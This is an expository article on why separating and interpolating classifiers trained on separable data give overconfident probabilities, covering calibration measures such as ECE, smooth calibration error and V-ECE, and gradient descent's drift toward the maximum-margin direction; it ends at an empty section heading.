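# Why maximum-margin and interpolating classifiers give badly calibrated probabilities

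## Predicted probabilities, calibration and separating classifiers

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or tumours into malignant or benign. A learning algorithm usually fits the rule to training examples whose categories are known, and the fitted classifier often outputs a probability along with the category. The probability can matter more than the category. A doctor will treat a 55 per cent risk of cancer differently from a 99 per cent risk, although cancer is the more likely diagnosis in both cases. Some of the most successful training methods produce classifiers that choose categories nearly as well as the data allow but give badly wrong probabilities, typically far too close to 0 or 1. This failure has several separate causes, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

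### Labels, logits and log loss

In binary classification, each input x is a list of d numbers, called features, and has a label Y equal to 0 or 1. The true conditional probability η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x. When η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, the same input can have either label, as when two patients with identical test results have different outcomes. This randomness is called label noise. Because of it, even the best classifier, which predicts 1 where η(x) > 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, is wrong at x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

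The standard linear model for such data is logistic regression. It has one weight per feature, and the weighted sum of the features, w·x, is called the logit. The logit can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. The predicted label depends only on the sign of the logit, so multiplying all the weights by ten pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any label. We therefore cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its weights are the right size.

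Training means choosing the weights, which requires a measure of how bad a prediction is. For a predicted probability p, log loss (also called cross-entropy) is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A prediction of 0.9 therefore has a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. Logistic regression uses the weights with the smallest average log loss over the n training examples. These are also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. The usual way to look for them is gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. For logistic regression, each step subtracts from the weights a small multiple of the average of (predicted probability − label) · x over the training set.

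### Calibration and two other virtues

A classifier that predicts the probability f(x) of label 1 is calibrated if, for every value p it outputs, a fraction p of the inputs with f(x) = p have label 1. For example, about 40 per cent of the points where it outputs 0.4 should have label 1 (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, 2023). A classifier is overconfident where it gives the favoured class a higher probability than the frequency with which that class is correct. The same model can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for repairing calibration, describes a model that outputs 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where the true frequency is 0.99. With more than two classes, researchers often check only top-class calibration, which compares the probability of the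 highest-scoring class with how often that class is correct.

Calibration error (CE) is the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the label frequency among inputs that receive that prediction. It is hard to estimate from finite data because few inputs share exactly the same prediction.

Calibration differs from both accuracy, the share of labels that a classifier gets right, and closeness to η(x). Probability error, E(f − η)², measures this closeness as the squared gap between the predicted and true probability at each input, averaged over inputs. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) call the probability error "calibration error" in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, and Błasiok and colleagues use "accuracy" for closeness to η.

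A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose a forecaster ignores the input and always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of label 1. It is calibrated because every input gets the same prediction, which equals the frequency of label 1 among those inputs. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are too spread out to be informative. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, one with η = 0.9 and the other with η = 0.1, and a constant prediction of 0.5. This prediction is calibrated but no better than a coin toss at identifying labels, whereas choosing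 the more likely label for each kind of input would be right 90% of the time.

Milder versions are harder to notice. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of people, 60 per cent of whom have cancer. The group could consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20 per cent do, so that nobody in it has a risk of 0.6.

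### What probability error consists of

An exact identity connects calibration with closeness to η. Write c = E[Y | f] for the label frequency among inputs that share a prediction; it is also the average of η over that group. Then f − η = (f − c) + (c − η). Squaring and averaging gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2E[(f − c)(c − η)]. Within a group that shares a prediction, f − c is constant, while c − η averages to zero because c is the group's average of η. The cross term vanishes, and what remains is

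E(f − η)² = E(f − E[Y | f])² + E(E[Y | f] − η)².

The first term on the right is squared calibration error, which averages the squared gaps instead of their absolute values. The second is the variance of η among inputs that get the same prediction, averaged over the predictions. It measures the information lost by grouping inputs, and Kull and Flach (2015) call it grouping loss in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*.

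To illustrate the two terms, suppose half of all inputs are of kind A, with η = 0.9, and half are of kind B, with η = 0.6, so the base rate is 0.75.

| Predictor | Output for A | Output for B | Squared calibration error | Information lost | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| True logits times five | 0.99998 | 0.884 | 0.0452 | 0 | 0.0452 |
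| 0.95 for everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |

All four predictors favour label 1 for every input and are right 75 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy possible, so accuracy does not distinguish them. The base-rate predictor is also calibrated, yet its probability is off by 0.15 for every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that such errors can be large in general, as long as f and η stay on the same side of one half.

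The overconfident predictor in the third row has twice the probability error of the base rate, but it is easier to correct. Its outputs still distinguish A from B, so replacing 0.99998 with 0.9 and 0.884 with 0.6 gives the true probabilities. The base rate can't be corrected this way because it gives A and B the same output. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show more generally that adjusting the outputs after training can lower only the first term, so the best possible adjustment gives c. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) proves that c is the best approximation to η from the score alone, both in squared error and in the wider family of Bregman divergences, which includes the excess log loss.

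A linear model groups inputs with the same w·x by giving them the same prediction, so weights that point in the wrong direction group inputs with different true probabilities η. Kull and Flach's example has eight instances with two features. η depends on the second feature, but both models they compare score by the first. One model outputs 0.9 for four instances where η averages 0.75, and 0.3 for the other four, where it averages 0.5. Half of this model's probability error comes from miscalibration and half from grouping.

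We observe only labels, not η, and label noise adds a term to the squared loss. The expected squared loss against the labels, E(f − Y)², equals the probability error plus the average of η(1 − η). For kinds A and B that average is 0.165, so even predicting the true probabilities gives a loss of 0.165. Predicting the base rate gives 0.1875. We can't tell from the total loss alone how much of it is avoidable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a squared loss of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

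### Separating classifiers and the margin

The geometry is easier to describe if the labels are written as +1 and −1. Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly, which means some weights w satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 for every training example i. An interpolating classifier fits every training label, including labels that are noise.

Two training points in the plane have label +1, at (1, 1) and (3, 0), and two have label −1, at (−1, 1) and (−4, −1). The vertical axis separates the two classes, and the weight vector w for this boundary points in the direction (1, 0). Rotating w by any angle under 45 degrees keeps all four points correctly classified but tilts the boundary towards one of the two upper points. A training point's margin is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side. For a point x with label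 y, the margin is y(w·x), with w scaled to length one. The smallest margin in the set is 1 with the vertical boundary and 0.37 after a rotation of 30 degrees. Every other boundary through the origin has a smallest margin below 1, so (1, 0) is the maximum-margin solution, the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The points at (3, 0) and (−4, −1) are further from the boundary than the other two, and moving them further out would not change the solution.

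On separable data this solution is unique. If two different directions had the same largest margin, their average, rescaled to length one, would have a larger margin. Many other classifiers also interpolate the same data. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study the whole set of unit-length weights that classify a training set correctly. For two Gaussian models of the data, with n small enough relative to d, they prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of this set have almost the same error rate on new data.

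### Why noisy labels become separable

With many points in a plane, noisy labels soon make separation impossible, because some point labelled −1 will be surrounded by points labelled +1. In high dimensions this obstacle disappears, as Wu and colleagues show with a short argument. Weights that fit every label exactly must satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n, which gives n linear equations in d unknowns. If the n inputs are linearly independent, which is possible only when d is at least n, these equations have a solution that separates the data whatever the labels are, even if they were chosen by coin tosses.

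Suppose a data set holds 1,000 inputs of kinds A and B, each with 1,000 irrelevant random measurements attached. About 250 of the labels will be 0. Some weighted sum of the random measurements separates exactly those inputs from the rest, and a separating classifier uses it. The same sum is useless for predicting the labels of new inputs. This sample is separable, but the population is not, since 40% of kind B inputs have label 0 regardless of their random measurements.

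Separation does not even need as many dimensions as samples. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the relevant count to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, so that any d of them are linearly independent. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label them, a hyperplane through the origin can separate

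C(n, d) = 2 × (the number of ways to choose at most d − 1 items out of n − 1).

Orhan (2014) sets out the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if some hyperplane that separates the existing points passes through the new one, because tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

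Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. This probability is 1 when d is at least n, exactly 1/2 when n = 2d, and about 1 in 1,900 for 40 points in 10 dimensions. As n and d grow, the transition sharpens around d/n = 1/2, with the probability approaching 1 above that ratio and 0 below it.

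Real labels are not pure coin tosses, and Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out what happens when they carry signal. Their features are Gaussian, their labels follow a logistic model, and n and d grow together with d/n fixed, a limit known as the proportional regime. For balanced labels, separation sets in once d/n exceeds

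h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²].

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true logit, and the label is +1 with probability σ(γX), where X is a standard normal variable. V is the label times X, Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. When γ = 0, the features carry no signal, the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, and its minimum is Cover's 1/2. As γ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, because the informative features already separate most of the points and the other dimensions only have to separate the rest. Unequal classes also lower the threshold, to 0.255 when 90 per cent of labels are +1 and the features are uninformative. In simulations with 4,000 samples, no data set was separable at ratios below 0.24, and all were separable at ratios above 0.28.

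A few thousand features can be enough for a linear model to separate ten thousand noisy examples. Neural networks are far more flexible, and many are overparameterized, with enough parameters to fit any labelling of the training set. According to *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), networks trained with log loss typically reach a late stage in which they classify every training example correctly.

### A proper loss and a puzzle

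A loss is proper if its expected value is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Let the label Y be 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Squared loss and log loss are both strictly proper. The expected squared loss of predicting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest only at p = q. The expected log loss has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) in p, so it falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. Absolute loss, |Y − p|, is not proper. When q = 0.6, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.2p, so the best prediction is 1.

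It follows that η has the smallest expected log loss of all possible predictors. Calibration requires only a weaker property. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs lowers its expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery note that if a fixed model contains the true distribution, the parameters that minimize a strictly proper loss approach the true ones as the sample grows. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, stated that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

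Błasiok and colleagues show that this is false in general, using a counterexample with one feature. Inputs with label 0 are uniform between −3 and 1, and inputs with label 1 are uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No sigmoid curve has this step shape, and the best-fitting one is severely miscalibrated, even though the model could predict a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. More data would not fix the miscalibration, because the model cannot represent the true probabilities.

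Minimizing a proper loss on training data can fail to give the true probabilities even when the model is correct. If the labels follow a logistic model exactly, with finite true weights β, then the predictions σ(β·x) equal η(x), so they are calibrated, and β minimizes the expected log loss. Gradient descent works on the same loss, averaged over training examples from the same population, and with many more samples than dimensions it ends up near β. But on separable data, as Candès and Sur note, the training loss has no finite minimizer, and the probabilities can get worse the longer the descent runs.

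## How calibration error is measured

Checking whether training has worsened a classifier's calibration is harder than checking its accuracy. You can tell from one true label whether a predicted label was right, but not whether 0.8 was the right probability. Few inputs get exactly the same predicted probability, so most researchers pool points with similar predictions.

### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

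The procedure starts with labelled test points that played no part in training. We divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and sort the test points into them by predicted probability. For each bin we compute the average prediction and the fraction of points with label 1. A reliability diagram plots this fraction against the average prediction, with one dot per bin, and a calibrated classifier has its dots near the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

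ECE = sum over bins of (share of points in the bin) × |average prediction − fraction with label 1|.

Here is the calculation for 100 test points and three bins.

| Bin | Points | Average prediction | Points with label 1 | Fraction with label 1 | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 40 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

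The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. Top-class calibration error is computed the same way, except that the probability of the favoured class (the confidence) replaces the prediction, and the fraction of examples classified correctly replaces the fraction with label 1. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. Many papers also use ECE for the exact calibration error, CE, but below it always means the binned estimate.

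### Too few bins, too many bins

If we put all 100 points into a single bin, the average prediction and the fraction with label 1 are both 0.52, so the ECE is zero. The predictions are too low in two of the original bins and too high in the third, and the errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes a classifier that outputs 1/4 and 3/4 equally often while the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the output. Its CE is 1/4, but its ECE with a single bin is zero. With unlimited data, pooling predictions can lower the measured error but never raise it. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows this with the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values.

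Limited data biases ECE in the opposite direction, upward. Even if the classifier in the table were perfectly calibrated, the fraction with label 1 in each bin would differ from the average prediction by chance, and because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these differences accumulate. With 40, 20 and 40 points in the bins, the expected ECE would be about 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect at a realistic scale by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with confidences distributed like those of an image classifier. They drew 200 test points at a time and computed ECE with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the estimates were systematically far above the true value of zero.

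Finer bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer points in each bin, which increases the noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) quantifies the trade-off for the case where the label frequency changes by at most L times the change in the prediction. With B bins of equal width and n test points, the expected error of ECE is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

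As the number of bins B grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The best B grows like n^(1/3), where n is the number of test points, and the bound then shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many test points. For L = 1 and 10,000 test points, the best B is about 49, which gives a bound of 0.12. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this bound, but so are many published differences between models.

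In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE could overestimate or underestimate the true calibration error, depending on the number of bins and the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of points had less bias than bins of equal width. They also used standard ECE to choose among three methods of repairing calibration for each of ten image classifiers. Their choice matched the best method, according to their best estimate of the true error, for only three classifiers. It matched for seven when they used their own estimator, which keeps adding equal-sized bins as long as the label frequencies rise from bin to bin.

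### Why exact CE can jump

Better binning would not remove every difficulty, because even exact CE can jump when a classifier's outputs change slightly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, a and b. Input a always has label 0 and b always has label 1. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs change to 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b, the CE jumps from 0 to 0.49, because every input with output 0.49 has label 0 and every input with output 0.51 has label 1. The ECE of the changed classifier depends on the number of equal-width bins. An odd number, if not too large, puts both outputs in the middle bin and gives an ECE of 0, while an even number puts a bin boundary at 0.5 and gives 0.49.

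The jump occurs because the small change splits one group of inputs into two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a continuous version, in which a constant prediction of 0.5 is given a very small slope. Each input then has a different output, so the label frequency at that output is η(x), and the CE becomes the average distance between f and η. This is a problem for models with real-valued outputs, because the CE can end up measuring something stricter than calibration.

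It also makes exact CE impossible to estimate without further assumptions. Suppose that all outputs are close to one half and no output occurs twice in the sample. The labels might be coin tosses, which would make the CE about 0, or each output might have a fixed label that switches erratically from one output to the next, which would make it about 1/2. The samples look the same in both cases, but squared CE is about 0 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so any estimator of it must be off by about 1/8 on average in at least one. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this limit, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

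These are worst cases, and real label frequencies rarely oscillate this much. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared ECE with a smoothed version that has no jumps, using various image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two gave nearly identical results.

### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error (smCE) removes the jumps by definition. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than its argument does. Let h be any 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction with values between −1 and 1. Then

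smCE = the largest possible value of E[(Y − f)·h(f)].

If a classifier is calibrated, the residual Y − f (the 0/1 label minus the predicted probability) averages zero at every value of f, so its product with any function h(f) also averages zero. If that product has a positive average for some h, the predictions are too low on average at some outputs where h is positive, or too high at some where h is negative.

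Without the Lipschitz condition, the best h would be +1 wherever the label frequency is above the prediction and −1 wherever it is below, and the maximum would equal the exact CE. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, attribute the difficulty of estimating CE to this unrestricted choice of h. For the outputs 0.49 and 0.51, reaching the full CE requires h to rise from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.02. A 1-Lipschitz function can rise by only 0.02 over that distance, so the smCE is 0.0049. This small value seems right for a classifier whose outputs are 0.01 away from perfect calibration.

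Błasiok and colleagues (2022) defined this distance precisely as how far, on average, the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. It can depend on the inputs as well as on the predictions and labels. They prove that smCE is within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the predictions and labels alone, and that the true distance is at most four times the square root of that smallest distance. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, give a simpler derivation based on the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution of predictions and labels into another.

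A low smCE does not make the predictions safe to act on. If we swap the labels in the two-point example, so that the input with output 0.49 always has label 1 and the input with output 0.51 always has label 0, the smCE is still only 0.0051. But someone who bets on label 1 whenever the output exceeds one half loses every bet. Exact CE limits such losses, but we can't estimate it in general. The 2026 paper also shows that adding random noise to the predictions before acting on them restores a weaker guarantee. In this example, enough noise would give the bettor close to even odds instead of a certain loss.

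### The post-processing gap

Another way to detect miscalibration is to try to correct it. The post-processing gap is the largest drop in expected squared loss available from replacing each output f with f + h(f), where h is again 1-Lipschitz and the corrected outputs stay between 0 and 1. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2·smCE.

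The proof rests on expanding the squared loss after a correction:

E(Y − f − h)² = E(Y − f)² − 2E[(Y − f)h] + E[h²].

The loss therefore drops by 2E[(Y − f)h] − E[h²]. The correction h helps only through the first term, which measures its correlation with the residual Y − f and is at most 2·smCE. Subtracting E[h²] can only reduce the drop, so the drop is also at most 2·smCE.

The lower bound uses the h with the largest correlation, s = smCE, scaled by s. Adding this correction to the prediction lowers the squared error by 2s² − s²E[h²], which is at least s² because h lies between −1 and 1. If the correction pushes an output below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearer of the two brings it closer to the label.

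The reduction in squared loss can equal the lower bound, smCE², or come close to the upper bound, 2·smCE. The classifier from the previous section that predicted 0.95 for everyone, when the base rate was 0.75, has an smCE of 0.2. Shifting every output down by 0.2 lowers the squared loss by 0.04, which is smCE². In the two-point example with outputs 0.49 and 0.51, the best allowed correction moves them to 0.48 and 0.52 and lowers the loss by 0.0097, just under 2·smCE.

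For log loss, the correction has to act on the logit, because correcting the probability directly can lower log loss by arbitrarily more than smCE. If logit corrections are limited to at most 4 and smCE is adapted to match, the inequality becomes 2·smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 4·smCE.

This result explains when minimizing a proper loss produces calibration. If a family of models can add any such correction to its own outputs, no correction can improve the member with the lowest expected loss, so that member is calibrated. Logistic regression can't adjust its outputs in this way, so it can remain miscalibrated on data that do not follow a logistic model. The result concerns expected loss on new data, not training loss. When a model interpolates a small training set, there may be no correction that lowers its training loss, even though a simple one would lower its test loss considerably. *L2-Regularized Empirical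 Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) bounds smCE on new data for certain models trained with an L2 penalty.

### Estimators with guarantees

Recent estimators aim to bound CE in a known direction. Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by sorting the test points by prediction and multiplying the residuals of each pair of neighbours. Neighbours have nearly the same prediction, so their residuals have nearly the same average, and the product estimates the square of that average. Squaring a single residual would also count the label noise, but the noise in two different labels is independent, so it averages out of the product. The expected estimate never exceeds squared CE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of the rises and falls in the gap between label frequency and prediction as the prediction goes from 0 to 1.

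An upper bound on calibration error is more useful for certifying that a classifier is well calibrated. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) provides two, each of which holds with a chosen probability at any sample size. The first assumes a limit on how much the label frequency rises and falls in total as the classifier's output increases. If the frequency only rises, this total is at most 1. The second avoids this assumption by adding a small random perturbation to each output. This averages the label frequencies of neighbouring outputs, which guarantees that the frequency varies smoothly. The bound then applies to the perturbed classifier. In tests on film reviews, spam and images, perturbations of about 1/64 hardly affected how well the classifiers ranked positive examples above negative ones.

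Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million samples to certify CE to within about 0.02 with the perturbation method. The theoretical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of samples, so a test set of 10,000 points would leave an uncertainty about ten times as large. Ordinary ECE did very well on three of their four synthetic problems. On the fourth, its error stayed large however much data they added, and a user with real data can't tell which kind of problem they have.

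*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator of the same name that approaches CE from below. CE is the largest value of E[(Y − f)·h(f)] over all functions h between −1 and 1. The estimator first fits a recalibration function, which maps outputs to corrected probabilities, on part of the test data. It then sets h to +1 where the correction is upwards and −1 where it is downwards, and averages (Y − f)·h(f) over the remaining points. It repeats this with the parts exchanged, so that all the data is used. No choice of h can give an expectation above the maximum, so the estimate is on average at most the true CE. A crude recalibration function is often good enough, since only the direction of its correction matters.

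V-ECE also splits the error exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. In the lowest bin of the three-bin table, the classifier favours label 0 with an average confidence of 0.90 but is right 80 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident. It is also overconfident in the highest bin, and it is underconfident in the middle bin if all outputs there are above one half. In that case, the ECE of 0.12 consists of 0.10 from overconfidence and 0.02 from underconfidence. V-ECE makes the same division without bins.

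Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary classifiers, using labels simulated from fitted label frequencies so that the true calibration error (CE) was known. The median estimate was 84 per cent of the true value. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same points overestimated CE in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for V-ECE and its variants. The gain in accuracy was smaller, and for ordinary CE the default V-ECE was statistically tied with ECE computed from 15 equal-sized bins. Most of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median CE of 0.012, and such small errors are the hardest to estimate.

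### Measuring interpolating models

An interpolating classifier gets every training label right, so the fraction of correct labels is 1 in every confidence bin, and the gap in each bin is 1 minus the average confidence. Its ECE on the training set is therefore the average of 1 − confidence over all training points, whatever the bins. With two classes, a training point with logit z on the correct side contributes 1/(1 + e^z), which lies between e^(−z)/2 and e^(−z), so training ECE falls to zero as the logits grow. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* proves the corresponding bounds for any number of classes.

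This happens regardless of how much label noise there is. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs of kinds A and B, no classifier can exceed 75 per cent accuracy on new inputs. If an interpolating classifier has logits of size 10 on the training set, its training ECE is below 0.00005. With logits of the same size on new inputs, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by at least 0.25 on average. Training smCE, log loss and squared loss also go to zero, so detecting the problem requires labels that the model has not fitted.

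On new data, the large logits push most predictions close to 0 or 1. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reported that most confidences of convolutional image networks fell into one or two of 15 bins. The middle bins may contain so few points that their dots in a reliability diagram are mostly noise, but these bins hardly affect ECE because their weights are small. Using bins with equal numbers of points does not add data in the middle of the range. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out that the edges of such bins can nearly coincide, which causes numerical problems.

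A greater concern is that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within the crowded top bin. Suppose that half the test points have a confidence of 0.94 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of almost 1 and are right 94 per cent of the time. With 15 equal-width bins, both halves fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.97, so the ECE is zero even though the CE is 0.06.

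ECE is a poor measure of how extreme the probabilities are, even without cancellation. The next table shows a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of new inputs and has the same confidence for all of them. The Brier score is the average squared loss.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.0900 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0999 | 0.100 | 0.921 |
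| 0.99999999 | 0.1000 | 0.100 | 1.842 |

As the confidence approaches 1, ECE and the Brier score both approach the error rate of 0.1, so they add no information beyond accuracy. They barely change when the predicted risk of error falls from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million. Log loss doubles over the same range and has no upper limit. When the logits are large, it is roughly the error rate times the average size of the logit on the mistakes. But a few mistakes can dominate it. Among 10,000 test points, one mistake with a logit of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the average.

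The classifier in the first row is perfectly calibrated, yet neither its log loss nor its Brier score is zero. To isolate the miscalibration, we can subtract the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. At a confidence of 0.9999, this leaves 0.596 for log loss and 0.010 for the Brier score. Berta and colleagues use the same subtraction to estimate squared CE and its log-loss counterpart. Dieye, Russolillo and Niang (2025), cited by Ciosek and colleagues, concluded from simulations that even without the subtraction, log loss or the Brier score is a better guide to calibration than ECE. When we compare models, though, a lower score may only mean that the model separates the classes better.

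## How training on separable data pushes probabilities to 0 and 1

Label noise normally keeps the weights of a logistic regression finite. If no boundary can put every training point on the correct side, larger weights raise the loss on the misclassified points, and beyond some size this outweighs the gain on the others. On separable data, some boundary classifies every training point correctly, so scaling up its weights always lowers the loss and the weights can grow without limit.

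### Why no finite weights minimize the loss

With labels +1 and −1, let m = y(w·x) be the signed logit of a training example. It is positive when the classifier gets the label right and, unlike the margin, it scales with the length of w. The example's log loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If w separates the data, every signed logit is positive, and doubling w doubles them all. The loss is 0.127 at m = 2, 0.018 at m = 4, and 0.0003 at m = 8. Scaling up w therefore brings the average loss as close to zero as we like, but never to zero, because each example's loss is positive at any finite m.

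No finite weights are optimal, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent can't get stuck at finite weights either. Let u be a fixed vector that separates the data. Moving any weights w a little in the direction of u raises every signed logit, so every term of the loss falls. The loss therefore has a downward slope at every finite w. Gradient descent with small enough steps brings the slope of a smooth loss like this one to zero, which can happen only if the weights grow without limit. Every signed logit then goes to infinity, and the predicted probability of every training label goes to 1.

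This argument holds whatever the true probability η(x) is. If an input has label 1 with probability 0.6 but happened to get label 0 in the training set, its predicted probability of label 0 still goes to 1.

### Growth like log t, in the maximum-margin direction

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes how the weights diverge. After t steps of gradient descent on separable data,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

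where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a signed logit of at least 1. This vector points in the maximum-margin direction, and its length is 1 divided by the margin of that solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and never grows faster than ln ln t. The length of w(t) therefore goes to infinity while its direction tends to the maximum-margin solution. The theorem holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size, and a similar one holds for more than two classes.

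The limiting direction of w depends only on the training points nearest the boundary, called support vectors. Each gradient descent step adds to w a multiple of the sum of (1 − p)·y·x over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. When the signed logit m is large, 1 − p is about e^(−m), so an example's influence falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary.

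The four training points from the first section illustrate this. Points (1, 1) and (3, 0) have label +1, and (−1, 1) and (−4, −1) have label −1. With w = (5, 0), their signed logits are 5, 15, 5 and 20. The factor 1 − p is about 22,000 times larger for (1, 1) than for (3, 0), so (1, 1) and (−1, 1) almost entirely determine the step. Multiplied by their labels, these two points become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their sum points along (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction. If w tilts to (5, 0.5), their signed logits become 5.5 and 4.5. The point (−1, 1) then has 2.7 times the weight of (1, 1), so the next step reduces the tilt.

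The logarithmic growth has the same cause. Once the direction has nearly settled, the signed logit m of a support vector grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m), so e^m grows in proportion to training time t, and m grows like ln t. The predicted probability that a support vector has the other label therefore shrinks like 1/t. For a point three times as far from the boundary as a support vector, it shrinks like 1/t³.

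Soudry and colleagues prove that the training loss falls like 1/t, while the distance between the direction of w(t) and its limit falls only like 1/ln t for almost every data set. Halving that distance can mean squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly growth of the norm, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin solution. A model can give extreme probabilities long before it is close to that solution.

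Any method that brings the training log loss to zero must send every signed logit to infinity, which pushes the training probabilities to 0 or 1 even if the method does not find the maximum-margin direction. In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, the optimizer Adam separated the training data but converged to a different direction from gradient descent.

### A worked example with two training points

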